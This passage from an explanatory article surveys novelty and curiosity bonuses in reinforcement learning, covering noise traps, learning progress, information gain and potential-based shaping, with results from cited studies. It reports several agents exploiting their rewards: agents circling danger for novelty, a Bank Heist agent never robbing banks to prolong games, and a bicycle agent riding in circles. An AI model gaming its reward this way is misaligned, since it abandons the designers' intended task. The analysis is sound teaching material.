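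This works for the coin screen, which has only two pictures. The target always gives the same output for a given picture, so the predictor learns both outputs and the bonus disappears. The agent no longer has to predict which picture comes next, so the bonus is closer to a smoothed visit count than to surprise about what happens next.

Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with a forward-prediction bonus and with no bonus on six Atari games in which rewards are rare.

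| Game | No bonus | Forward-prediction error | Random network distillation | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent became the first to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level. The forward-prediction agent, which kept moving back and forth between two rooms, did much worse than an agent with no bonus.

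The successful agent was still poor at planning ahead. To finish the first level, it needed to save two keys for the final doors instead of using them on nearer ones, and it did so only rarely and by accident. *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?* (Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal) finds that random network distillation neither measures novelty accurately nor maximises it well, so something other than novelty-seeking may explain the agent's success.

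Once the agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the points they knew how to get, they kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive. If so, the bonus for unfamiliar images was in practice rewarding the agents for seeking danger.

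The method fails on static because static rarely repeats. A screen of 200 pixels, each either on or off, can show more than 10⁶⁰ different pictures. The target's output for each picture is fixed, but the predictor can train on only a tiny fraction of them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in small grid mazes by giving agents an otherwise useless action that filled about half of the next observation with random values. Agents using random network distillation explored well without this action and poorly with it.

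### Subtracting the noise

Another remedy keeps the forward model and removes the part of its error that comes from randomness. An earlier version of Mavor-Parker and colleagues' paper, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), divides the expected error into three parts: noise in the world, error from the model's inability to represent the truth, and error from having seen too little data. A curious agent should seek only the last part, which more data would remove, but it observes only the total.

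Their agent therefore makes two predictions at each step, what it will observe and how much the observation will vary. The bonus is

bonus = squared error − η × predicted variance

For the coin, a well-trained model predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. With η = 1, the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the learnable room, where the true noise is zero, an ideal version would still give the full bonus of 2.

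The model learns the variance by minimising

squared error / variance + λ × log(variance)

Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so the model can't label everything as noise. With λ = 1, the coin's best variance is exactly 0.25. But a model that hasn't yet learned the room also makes large errors there. If the variance estimate adjusts faster than the prediction improves, the model will attribute these errors to noise and cancel the bonus for something learnable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a clean separation, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer needs them most.

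In their grid mazes, the television hardly affected agents with this correction, but it made ordinary prediction-error agents visit far fewer states. They also modified *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* by adding an action that replaced the next image with random photographs, and trained agents on the bonus alone. Random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did better than the corrected agent when there were no photographs, but the corrected agent did best once they were added, because the other two kept choosing the action that showed them.

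The result depended heavily on λ in the grid mazes. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the agent found 92 new states with the television present. With λ = 1 it found only 5, although it found 85 without the television. The lower setting makes the agent more cautious because it overestimates the noise. For the coin, the variance that minimises the formula when λ = 0.1 is 2.5, ten times the true noise, so the bonus would be negative and drive the agent away. In the mazes, Mavor-Parker and colleagues limited the bonus to values between 0 and 1, which would turn this penalty into zero.

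In *Bank Heist*, one version of the corrected agent learned that the police leave the car alone if it never robs a bank. It could then drive through the mazes for so long that single games outlasted the planned training. The agent explored well or extremely well in four of five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth.

### Rewarding learning progress

The third remedy is the bonus for learning progress that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. He later redefined the idea as progress in compressing experience, which some writers have since suggested as a value for AI.

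In the example, the room's error falls from 1 to 0.5 on the first visit, which gives a reward of 0.5. The second visit gives 0.25, the third 0.125, and so on. The rewards from all visits add up to 1, the error the agent started with. The coin's error never falls, so the screen gives no reward. With exact measurements, the three types of bonus would give the following rewards.

| Bonus | Coin screen | Learnable room |
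|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25 a step, forever | 2 in total |
| Error minus noise | 0 | 2 in total |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 in total |

The hard part of rewarding progress is measuring it, and Pathak and colleagues rejected the approach in 2017 because they knew of no computationally practical way to do so. The obvious method, comparing the model's error on an observation before and after training on that observation, rewards memorising noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the coin lands heads, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way to 1. The error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, which looks like progress, although the new prediction of 0.55 is slightly worse for the next flip. If the model keeps adjusting like this, the agent earns an average reward of 0.05 per flip indefinitely. After about 20 flips, it has earned as much from the screen as it ever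 will from the room.

The method of Hou and colleagues, *Learning Progress Monitoring*, avoids this error by testing the model on observations it has not yet trained on. The agent updates its forward model at regular intervals. A second network, the *error model*, learns how large the forward model's errors were before the latest update. The bonus is

bonus = expected log error before the update − log error now

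For the coin, the two terms are equal, so the bonus is zero. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the bonus is zero exactly when the agent's information gain is zero. They also show that this kind of guarantee requires the error model, because comparing with one earlier model can produce a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something.

With the logarithm, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.005 gives the same bonus as reducing it from 1 to 0.5. If the model updated after every visit to the learnable room, the agent would receive about 0.69 per visit for as long as the error kept halving, instead of a total of 1 across all visits. A real model eventually stops improving, but until then the agent has as much reason to refine predictions that are already nearly right as to start learning something new.

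Hou and colleagues tested the method in *Mountain Car*, a simple simulation in which an agent drives a car between hills. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive a random observation.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% |
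| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Time needed to get there from remembered states | 82% | 54% |
| Distance between states | 89% | 32% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Error minus noise | 33% | 13% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 91% | 13% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage to noise, but four other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its coverage varied between them by more than the six points separating it from the next method.

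The results were similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. Without noise, another method visited the most places, 1,276. The learning-progress method visited the most when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action brought up a random photograph (1,340). It also scored highest in four of six Atari games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it earned points within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million to reach comparable scores.

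The noise-subtracting agent did much worse in these tests than in those of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. On pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random, its bonus favoured the random pairs at first and took about 400 training steps to fall to zero for both kinds, compared with about 150 for Learning Progress Monitoring. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because the correction is so sensitive to λ, but slow separation of noise from ignorance is also an expected weakness of the method.

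*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) criticizes Schmidhuber's bonus because it depends only on the latest observation, while a good model needs low error on everything the agent has seen. Ideally, the agent would be rewarded for the total reduction in error over its history, but calculating this directly means re-testing the model on every past observation at every step.

A cancellation makes the calculation unnecessary. If the error on one observation goes from x₀ to x₁ to x₂ and so on, the sum of the reductions is

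(x₀ − x₁) + (x₁ − x₂) + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ) = x₀ − xₙ

With no discounting, the agent therefore earns, on each visit, the error at that time minus the error that will remain on the same observation at the end of training. For the coin, this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the room, it is 1, ½, ¼ and so on, for a total of 2.

The agent can't know in advance how much error will remain, so a network called the *critic* estimates it from the errors left after each round of training. The critic's mistakes tend to correct themselves. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning for the bonus, and the extra data raise the estimate until the bonus vanishes. The estimate also covers errors that the model is too limited to remove, so an encrypted film should also stop earning the agent a bonus.

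This formula is nearly the same as subtracting predicted variance, except that the amount to subtract is estimated differently. Prediction error is the special case where the estimate is always zero, and one-step learning progress is the case where it equals the error after one update.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the bonus on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. Its score is the model's average error on the left half, which is the learnable one, so lower is better.

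| Method | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Critic that knows the true noise | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, using position | 2.22 |
| Random wandering | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, using the picture | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would score 7.07. The prediction-error agent entered the noisy half within a few thousand steps and stayed there, so it learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Curiosity-Critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent that moved at random.

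One-step learning progress did worse than random wandering. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to measuring progress from single, noisy samples, and the false progress in the coin example could also contribute. The result for visit counts is harder to explain. An agent that went everywhere equally often would spend half its time in the learnable half, more than it does when wandering randomly, so the agent probably failed to learn the behaviour its bonus rewarded.

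The comparison leaves out the noise-subtracting agent, the method most similar to Curiosity-Critic. The grid is also unusually simple, because every cell is either perfectly learnable or pure noise, and an agent moving at random easily reaches both halves. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on video games or robots.

### What surprise stood in for

Taken literally, a prediction-error bonus encodes a preference for making wrong predictions. An agent that watches static forever satisfies that preference perfectly, and its learning is working correctly. Researchers still treat this as a failure and change the bonus, because they wanted the agent to seek unpredictability only as a sign that there was something to learn. In a world without randomness, prediction error is a reliable sign of this for a capable enough model, because more experience can remove every error. Random events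 keep producing errors even when there is nothing left to learn, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus for watching them.

The repaired bonuses are closer to what people, on reflection, would want from novelty, although people also spend time on randomness when they can't tell that they are making no progress. But like bonuses based on lifetime visit counts, the repaired bonuses eventually disappear. Once the agent has learned the room, it gets no bonus for returning, however long it has been away.

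An agent that forgets is an exception. Bhaskara and Wang point out that neither of Schmidhuber's bonuses discourages the model from getting worse at things it learned earlier. If the model's error in the room rose back to 1 while the agent was elsewhere, a bonus for learning progress would give the agent another 1 for learning the room again. The agent could alternate between two rooms forever, like the diner with her curry and soup, but only because learning each room made it forget the other.

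These tests also rest on the assumption that only what comes next is worth learning. The random photographs in the *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* experiments came from a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. No model can predict which one will appear, so the repaired bonuses should eventually fall to zero for them, as they do for static. But a person who had never seen a frog could learn what one looks like from those pictures, whatever order they came in.

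## Rewarding information about the world

Subtracting predicted noise and tracking learning progress both use prediction errors to estimate how much an agent has left to learn. An information bonus measures this more directly. The agent assigns probabilities to a set of ways the world might work, and receives a reward when an observation makes it less uncertain about which one is true. It gets no such reward for watching static, because static doesn't change the probabilities.

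### Surprise and information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible values of X have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(X) = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂ − …

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits per toss, and a certain outcome has 0. Each −log₂ term in the formula is one outcome's surprise, so entropy is the average surprise. An agent with a surprise bonus and accurate forecasts therefore earns an average bonus equal to the entropy of what it observes.

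*Information gain* is how much the agent expects an observation X to reduce its uncertainty about W, the way the world works:

information gain = H(W) − H(W | X)

The average information that an observation X gives about the world W is H(W) − H(W | X), where H(W | X) is the average uncertainty about W that remains after seeing X. It also equals H(X) − H(X | W), the average surprise of the observation minus the average surprise it would still cause someone who already knew how the world worked. The subtraction removes surprise due to pure randomness.

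Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair. Each toss carries 1 bit of surprise, but the information gain is 0 because the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin. Now suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent considers every probability of heads equally likely. The first toss again carries 1 bit of surprise. Someone who knew the bias would expect 0.72 bits of surprise, averaged over all possible biases, so the toss provides the remaining 0.28 bits as information about the bias.

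| Toss | Fair coin: surprise | Fair coin: information | Unknown coin: surprise | Unknown coin: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 10th | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 100th | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

A surprise bonus for the unknown coin levels off at 0.72 bits per toss, whereas an information bonus keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it, because the agent can always measure the bias a little more precisely. Each additional bit of information about the bias takes about three times as many new tosses as the agent has already seen.

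An agent can also measure information by how much its beliefs change. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* adds up new × log₂(new/old) over all possible worlds, where "old" and "new" are a world's probabilities before and after the observation. If two possible worlds start at 50% each and an observation moves them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is 0, however unlikely the observation was. The average divergence over everything the agent might observe equals the information gain.

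### Estimating information gain in large agents

This calculation is easy for a coin but impractical for a neural network, where each of many thousands of connections could have any strength. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates it by giving each connection a bell curve of plausible strengths instead of a single value. After each observation, the program works out how training on it would shift and narrow the curves. The bonus is the divergence between the old and new curves, summed over all connections. For example, a curve whose mean moves from 0 to 0.5 and whose spread shrinks from 1 to 0.8 contributes 0.24 bits.

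Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated movement tasks that give a reward only for success, such as driving a car out of a valley or swinging a pole upright. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and VIME did much better. Counting visits would have been impractical for the larger robots in the same set of tasks. Describing one walking robot's state and action takes 26 numbers, so dividing each number into just ten bins would require a table with 10²⁶ entries.

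VIME also divides each bonus by a typical recent value, which changes the preference it encodes. If one place offers twice as much information as another, its bonus stays twice as large even when both amounts are tiny. Houthooft and colleagues expect the differences between bonuses to disappear once the model is complete, but until then the size of a bonus doesn't indicate how much the agent has left to learn.

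They also found a link to Schmidhuber's later proposal to reward progress in compressing experience. If the agent's beliefs are ideal, that reward equals the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. The two versions are nearly equal when beliefs change only slightly, and they performed about equally well in the experiments.

A simpler approach is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five models of the same environment, each from a different random starting point and on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions. For the screen that shows coin flips, the models might at first predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which gives a bonus of 0.06. After enough flips, all five predict about 0.5, so the bonus is almost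 zero, although each model's squared error is still 0.25.

Pathak and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A prediction-error bonus stayed higher for the 1s however long training continued, but the disagreement bonus fell to almost zero for both. In a maze with a television and a remote control, the disagreement agent outperformed one that sought prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well. However, noise reduced the disagreement method's coverage in Hou and colleagues' *Mountain Car* test.

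The disagreement bonus depends only on predictions, so an agent can calculate it before acting. Pathak and colleagues used this bonus to train a real robot arm, which learned to touch unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the arm trained on disagreement also used a faster training method that doesn't work with the prediction-error bonus. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) treats disagreement as an estimate of expected information gain and has the agent plan towards places where it expects its models to disagree, instead of returning to places that have already surprised it.

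Caron and colleagues point out that VIME and these planning methods had no proof that their bonuses fade. In a 2025 paper, they prove that information-gain bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment and rewards work. They also compare several ways to estimate the gain, including groups of neural networks and *Gaussian processes*, which give every prediction a margin of error that is wider far from past data. Agents that combined these bonuses with planning several steps ahead clearly outperformed other methods in environments where rewards are rare.

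Simple estimates of information gain sometimes work better than elaborate ones. In Keller and colleagues' comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, simple disagreement improved average performance across nine settings by 19.8%. Two more complex estimates improved it by 18.0% and 10.7%, and a plain prediction-error bonus improved it by 17.7%. Designers may therefore gain little from measuring information well unless their environment contains a lot of distracting noise.

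### Agents that seek only knowledge

In all these methods, designers can add the bonus to a task reward. Theorists have also studied *knowledge-seeking agents*, whose only objective is to learn. Aslanides describes three in *AIXIjs*. The Shannon agent's reward is the surprise of each observation, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent had assigned to that observation. The Square agent's reward is −p, which is also higher for less probable observations. The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward is the reduction in entropy of its beliefs about which world it is in.

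In a world without randomness, the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents have the same goal. Someone who knew how such a world worked would never be surprised, so H(X | W) is 0 and all surprise is information about the world. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), each agent eventually behaves as well as possible by its own standards in every such world that a computer could simulate. In a partly random world, their goals differ, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that noise distracts the Shannon agent from working out which world it is in.

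In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined the Kullback–Leibler agent for worlds with randomness and proved that it does not count noise as information. They also proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. This requires no aversion to harm, since an agent stuck in a trap has little left to learn.

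In their main example, the agent considers every random world that a computer could simulate and gives simpler worlds higher probability. No program can do this calculation exactly, so the agent is an ideal to compare real methods with. Viteri and colleagues point out that the prediction result covers only what could still happen from the agent's present situation, not opportunities the agent has already lost.

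### Could one agent's history replace another's?

Viteri and colleagues therefore compare agents by everything they could have learned since the start. Suppose agents A and B begin in the same unknown world. After A has collected its history, a separate program, the *decoder*, tries to turn that history into one that B might have produced. The decoder can use random numbers but doesn't know which world A was in. If its output can match B's histories to any desired accuracy in every possible world, A has explored at least as well as B. If also no decoder can do the reverse, A has explored strictly better. A may take longer than B, because the test doesn't measure speed.

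In the alarm machine example, the agent chooses at startup between learning whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping the display on. While the display is on, each button press makes it show a digit the agent chose and a random colour.

An inspecting agent's history contains the answer and every later alarm signal. A decoder can add digits and colours made up by the known rule to reproduce anything a playing agent would have seen. It can't reliably reconstruct an inspecting agent's history from a playing agent's, because after any period of silence the playing agent's history looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. The decoder's best option is to guess the answer to the inspection, which gives an error of ½ on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2, however long the agent then listens.

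This standard is strict because the decoder must succeed in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings extremely late. Viteri and colleagues set the initial probability that the alarm never rings at ½ and make each later alarm time half as likely as the one before. After ten silent readings, the chance of a later alarm is about 0.1%, so a playing agent that cares only about being right on average loses very little by skipping the inspection.

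### Rewards that choose the display

Several popular bonuses make playing the better choice. The first row of the table below uses an agent that always presses the same button.

| Bonus | Agent that plays | Agent that inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based, total over 64 steps | about 24 | at most 16.4 |
| Surprise, per display reading | 1 bit | 0 |
| Empowerment, long-run average per step | 0.5 bits | 0 |

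After inspection, the agent sees almost only zeros, so its count-based bonus shrinks quickly. The display keeps producing a mixture of labels, each with its own count. Caron and colleagues note that a count-based bonus can be read as a measure of information, but the information is about how often each observation occurs. The alarm machine is a case where this differs from information about how the world works.

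With a surprise bonus or the Square reward, inspecting earns no more than playing at any step, so a more patient agent still prefers to play. Empowerment, which rewards influence over what happens next, favours the display because the agent can choose the digit, whereas an agent that has inspected knows just as much about the buttons but can no longer use them.

Other rewards fail in even smaller worlds, where one action reveals an unknown bit and the alternatives reveal nothing. One such reward encourages both unpredictable actions and unpredictable results. In Viteri and colleagues' example, the agent can read the bit, which has one possible result, or make a random move, which has two. The reward is highest when all three results are equally likely, so the best policy reads the bit only a third of the time. *Diversity Is All You Need* rewards an agent for learning several skills that lead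 to recognisably different states, and its best policies read the bit at most half the time. A reward for visiting states evenly never leads the agent to read it. These failures don't depend on unlikely late alarms, because an agent that misses the bit never gets another chance to learn it.

Rewarding compression can fail too. Suppose one button reveals the unknown bit, the other shows a random bit, and the machine then repeats the displayed bit forever. Both kinds of history have the same form, so a program whose compression doesn't depend on how the buttons are connected can't distinguish histories that contain evidence about the world from those that don't. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any such ideal compressor, a best policy presses the uninformative button under one of the two ways of connecting the buttons.

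### Three bits in stages or four at once

A reward based on beliefs can also favour the wrong kind of learning. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, a world consists of four unknown bits, and all 16 possible worlds are equally likely. One action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals three, one per step, and the agent never learns the fourth.

Information gain is compared with three other ways to measure a change in beliefs. The *Absolute* reward adds up how much each world's probability changes, whether up or down. The *Brier* reward squares these changes before adding them. The *Hellinger* reward does the same with changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

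| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Absolute reward adds up the sizes of all the changes in probability. If the agent learns everything at once, the true world's probability rises by 15/16 and the other 15 fall by 1/16 each, for a total of 30/16, or 1.88. If it learns one bit, eight of the 16 worlds rise from 1/16 to 1/8 and the other eight fall to 0, for a total of 1. The next two bits also give 1 each. Learning one bit at a time earns more in total because some probabilities rise and later fall, and the reward counts both movements.

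Information gain avoids this because its total depends only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. Learning three bits in stages reduces the entropy from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1, and the reductions add up to 3 however the agent divides them. With the Absolute and Hellinger rewards, the agent prefers the stages in the four-bit world for any discount factor of at least 0.9. It does choose inspection on the alarm machine under both rewards, so success in one environment doesn't guarantee success in another.

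The staged option is a worse way to explore, but it is less strange as a description of what someone enjoys. A reader may prefer following a detective story for 300 pages to learning the culprit's name on the first page, even if the story leaves one minor question unanswered. A reward for the path of discovery could suit that reader better than a reward for information gain, although it would also reward being misled and then corrected.

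### When information gain succeeds

Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds, each starts with a probability above zero, and the agent has finitely many actions and observations. If some policy can gather all the evidence that any policy could, then a policy achieves the highest total exactly when it gathers all that evidence. The Brier reward has the same guarantee. Computer-checked proofs accompany the mathematical results.

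When the number of worlds is finite, the average error limits how large the worst error can be. If there are ten equally likely worlds and a decoder's average error is 0.001, its error in any single world can't exceed 0.01. With infinitely many worlds, some have probabilities so small that a large error in them barely affects the average.

The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds, one for each possible delay and one in which the alarm never rings. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and gains information as follows.

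| Alarm readings so far | Inspects at startup | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.59 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The inspecting agent has earned more at every finite time. Over an unlimited lifetime, both agents earn 2 bits, because listening eventually detects any alarm that rings and a long silence makes a later alarm very unlikely. An agent that maximises its unlimited total is therefore indifferent between inspecting and listening. Even a very slight discount makes it prefer inspecting, which provides the information sooner.

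The guarantee does hold for some infinite sets of worlds, roughly those in which any sequence of increasingly similar worlds approaches another world in the set. The alarm worlds lack this property because, as the delay grows, they approach a world the agent has already ruled out, in which inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does.

The theorem assumes an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly and finds the best policy. VIME and disagreement only approximate the information gain, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them. A reward also cannot help an agent get evidence that the environment makes unavailable. For example, if an agent can read either of two unknown bits but never both, every policy leaves at least one bit unknown.

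Viteri and colleagues construct a score from the test to cover every set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted total of the errors in reproducing the histories of many alternative plans from the agent's own history. It rises with every strict improvement in exploration, but no general method can calculate it. For example, an agent might press an informative button only after some other program finishes running. Scoring that agent accurately would reveal whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine that.

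### Results in 22 small sets of worlds

Viteri and colleagues then compared simplified versions of this score with familiar rewards in 22 cases, each with four or eight possible worlds. They calculated the best three-step policy for each objective directly, without training an agent by trial and error. They measured how well each policy's history could reproduce the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans. The version that minimised the average reproduction error beat the Brier reward in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two.

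A second comparison favoured keeping some of the older reward. For each case, it minimised a policy's largest reproduction error while requiring the policy to earn at least as much Brier reward as the one from the first comparison. The new policy did better in 15 cases, tied in one and did worse in six. In 21 of these 22 pairs, neither policy's history could reproduce the other's, so in those pairs the two policies had gathered different evidence, rather than one simply gathering more.

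They also gave the agents more steps. In each case they used the three-step policies chosen by six objectives as references, and they counted the cases in which a new policy could reproduce all six to within 0.02.

| Objective | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count-based bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
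| Smallest average reproduction error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest maximum reproduction error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Information gain and Brier did better than both new objectives with four steps but worse with five. With five steps and a stricter tolerance of 0.01, Brier tied with the average-error objective. The count-based bonus did only slightly better than random actions. Viteri and colleagues designed the comparisons after looking at the cases, and an earlier version of their objective had won none of ten comparisons with Brier. The study therefore gives designers no clear reason to replace information gain, but it suggests that count-based bonuses are a poor substitute when the goal is to gather evidence about the world.

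### After the world is known

If the number of possible worlds is finite, the total information an agent can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its initial beliefs. That is 4 bits for 16 equally likely worlds and about 20 bits for a million. If designers give one unit of reward per bit, an agent that starts with a million equally likely worlds can expect at most about 20 units from learning over its lifetime. If each exploratory step reduces task reward by 0.2, the bonus can offset about 100 such steps. A count-based bonus also becomes small in a finite world, but its total keeps growing.

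Rewarding information gain helps an agent learn but does not give it a lasting preference for variety. Information gain meets the requirement for learnable novelty better than any bonus based on surprise. But once the agent knows its world, the reward stops, and the agent has no preference between touring four familiar rooms and staying in one.

The amount of information in something doesn't match how interesting people find it. A printed table of a million random digits never changes, so an agent can learn it, and a reader who has never seen it would gain about 3.3 million bits. An information bonus for learning everything about the world would reward reading the table far more than reading a short story, even if the digits could never improve a decision. Designers can exclude the digits from what the agent is supposed to learn, but then they have to decide which facts are worth knowing.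 They face a similar problem when they choose labels for a visit count.

An information bonus can persist when the world changes. In the earlier example, option B has a 5% chance of being redrawn in each round. An agent that has just seen it return 0 would gain 0.14 bits by trying it again in the next round, 0.69 bits after 12 rounds, and nearly 1 bit after a very long gap. The gain grows because the agent's knowledge goes out of date. The diner who alternates curry and soup would get no such bonus, since she already knows how both dishes taste.

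## Setting the size of the bonus and withdrawing it

An information bonus falls to zero once the agent has nothing left to learn, but many other novelty bonuses continue until the designer withdraws them. The designer therefore has to decide how large to make these bonuses and how to end them.

### A dull route and a varied route

A delivery robot chooses between two routes on every trip. The dull route gives a task reward of 1 and the varied route gives 0.9. If the designer adds a constant bonus of 0.25 for taking the varied route, its total reward rises to 1.15. The robot then maximizes its total reward by always taking the varied route, and it loses 0.1 in task reward on every trip.

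Suppose the bonus is 1/√N instead, where N is the number of trips on the varied route, including the current one. The varied route then gives 1.9 in total on the first trip, 1.1 on the 25th and 1.0 on the 100th. The dull route also gives 1.0, so the robot goes back to it after about 100 trips.

| Bonus for the varied route | Trips before the robot prefers the dull route | Task reward lost |
|---|---|---|
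| Constant 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 0.25 | no limit | 0.1 a trip, forever |
| 0.25, fading steadily to zero over 1,000 trips | 600 | 60 |
| 0.5/√N | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1/√N | 100 | 10 |
| 2/√N | 400 | 40 |

A constant bonus below 0.1 has no effect on the robot's choice, and one above 0.1 makes it prefer the varied route permanently. With the count-based bonus, the preference is temporary, and doubling β makes it last four times as long.

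A preset schedule for fading the bonus takes no account of what the robot has learned, so the bonus may end before the robot has found anything useful or continue long after there is nothing left to find. Caron and colleagues therefore favour bonuses that fade on their own as the agent learns. With either method, withdrawing the bonus changes only later rewards, and the agent may keep the habits it has already acquired.

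### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers can also build a bonus that doesn't change which policy is best, however long it lasts. The idea came from failures of *reward shaping*, which adds rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

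Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1. An agent that doesn't discount later rewards can repeat these two steps forever and collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

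Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and γ is 1, a step forward earns 3 and a step back loses 3. The loop now costs 2, exactly what it cost before the designer added a bonus.

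The same cancellation happens on any path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus therefore changes every policy's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every path eventually reaches a fixed end state. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original one, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

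A bonus that cancels out can still speed up learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true long-run value of each state. With that potential, the best action in any state is worth 0 and every worse action is worth less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate can help. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it whose initial estimates include the potentials. The bonus therefore works as a first guess about which states are promising.

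For the same reason, a potential-based bonus can't give the delivery robot a lasting preference for the varied route. Suppose that route has a potential of 10, the dull route has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Switching to the varied route earns a bonus of 9.9, but each further trip on it brings a penalty of 0.1. If the robot stays on that route forever, the discounted penalties add up to 9.9, which cancels the initial bonus.

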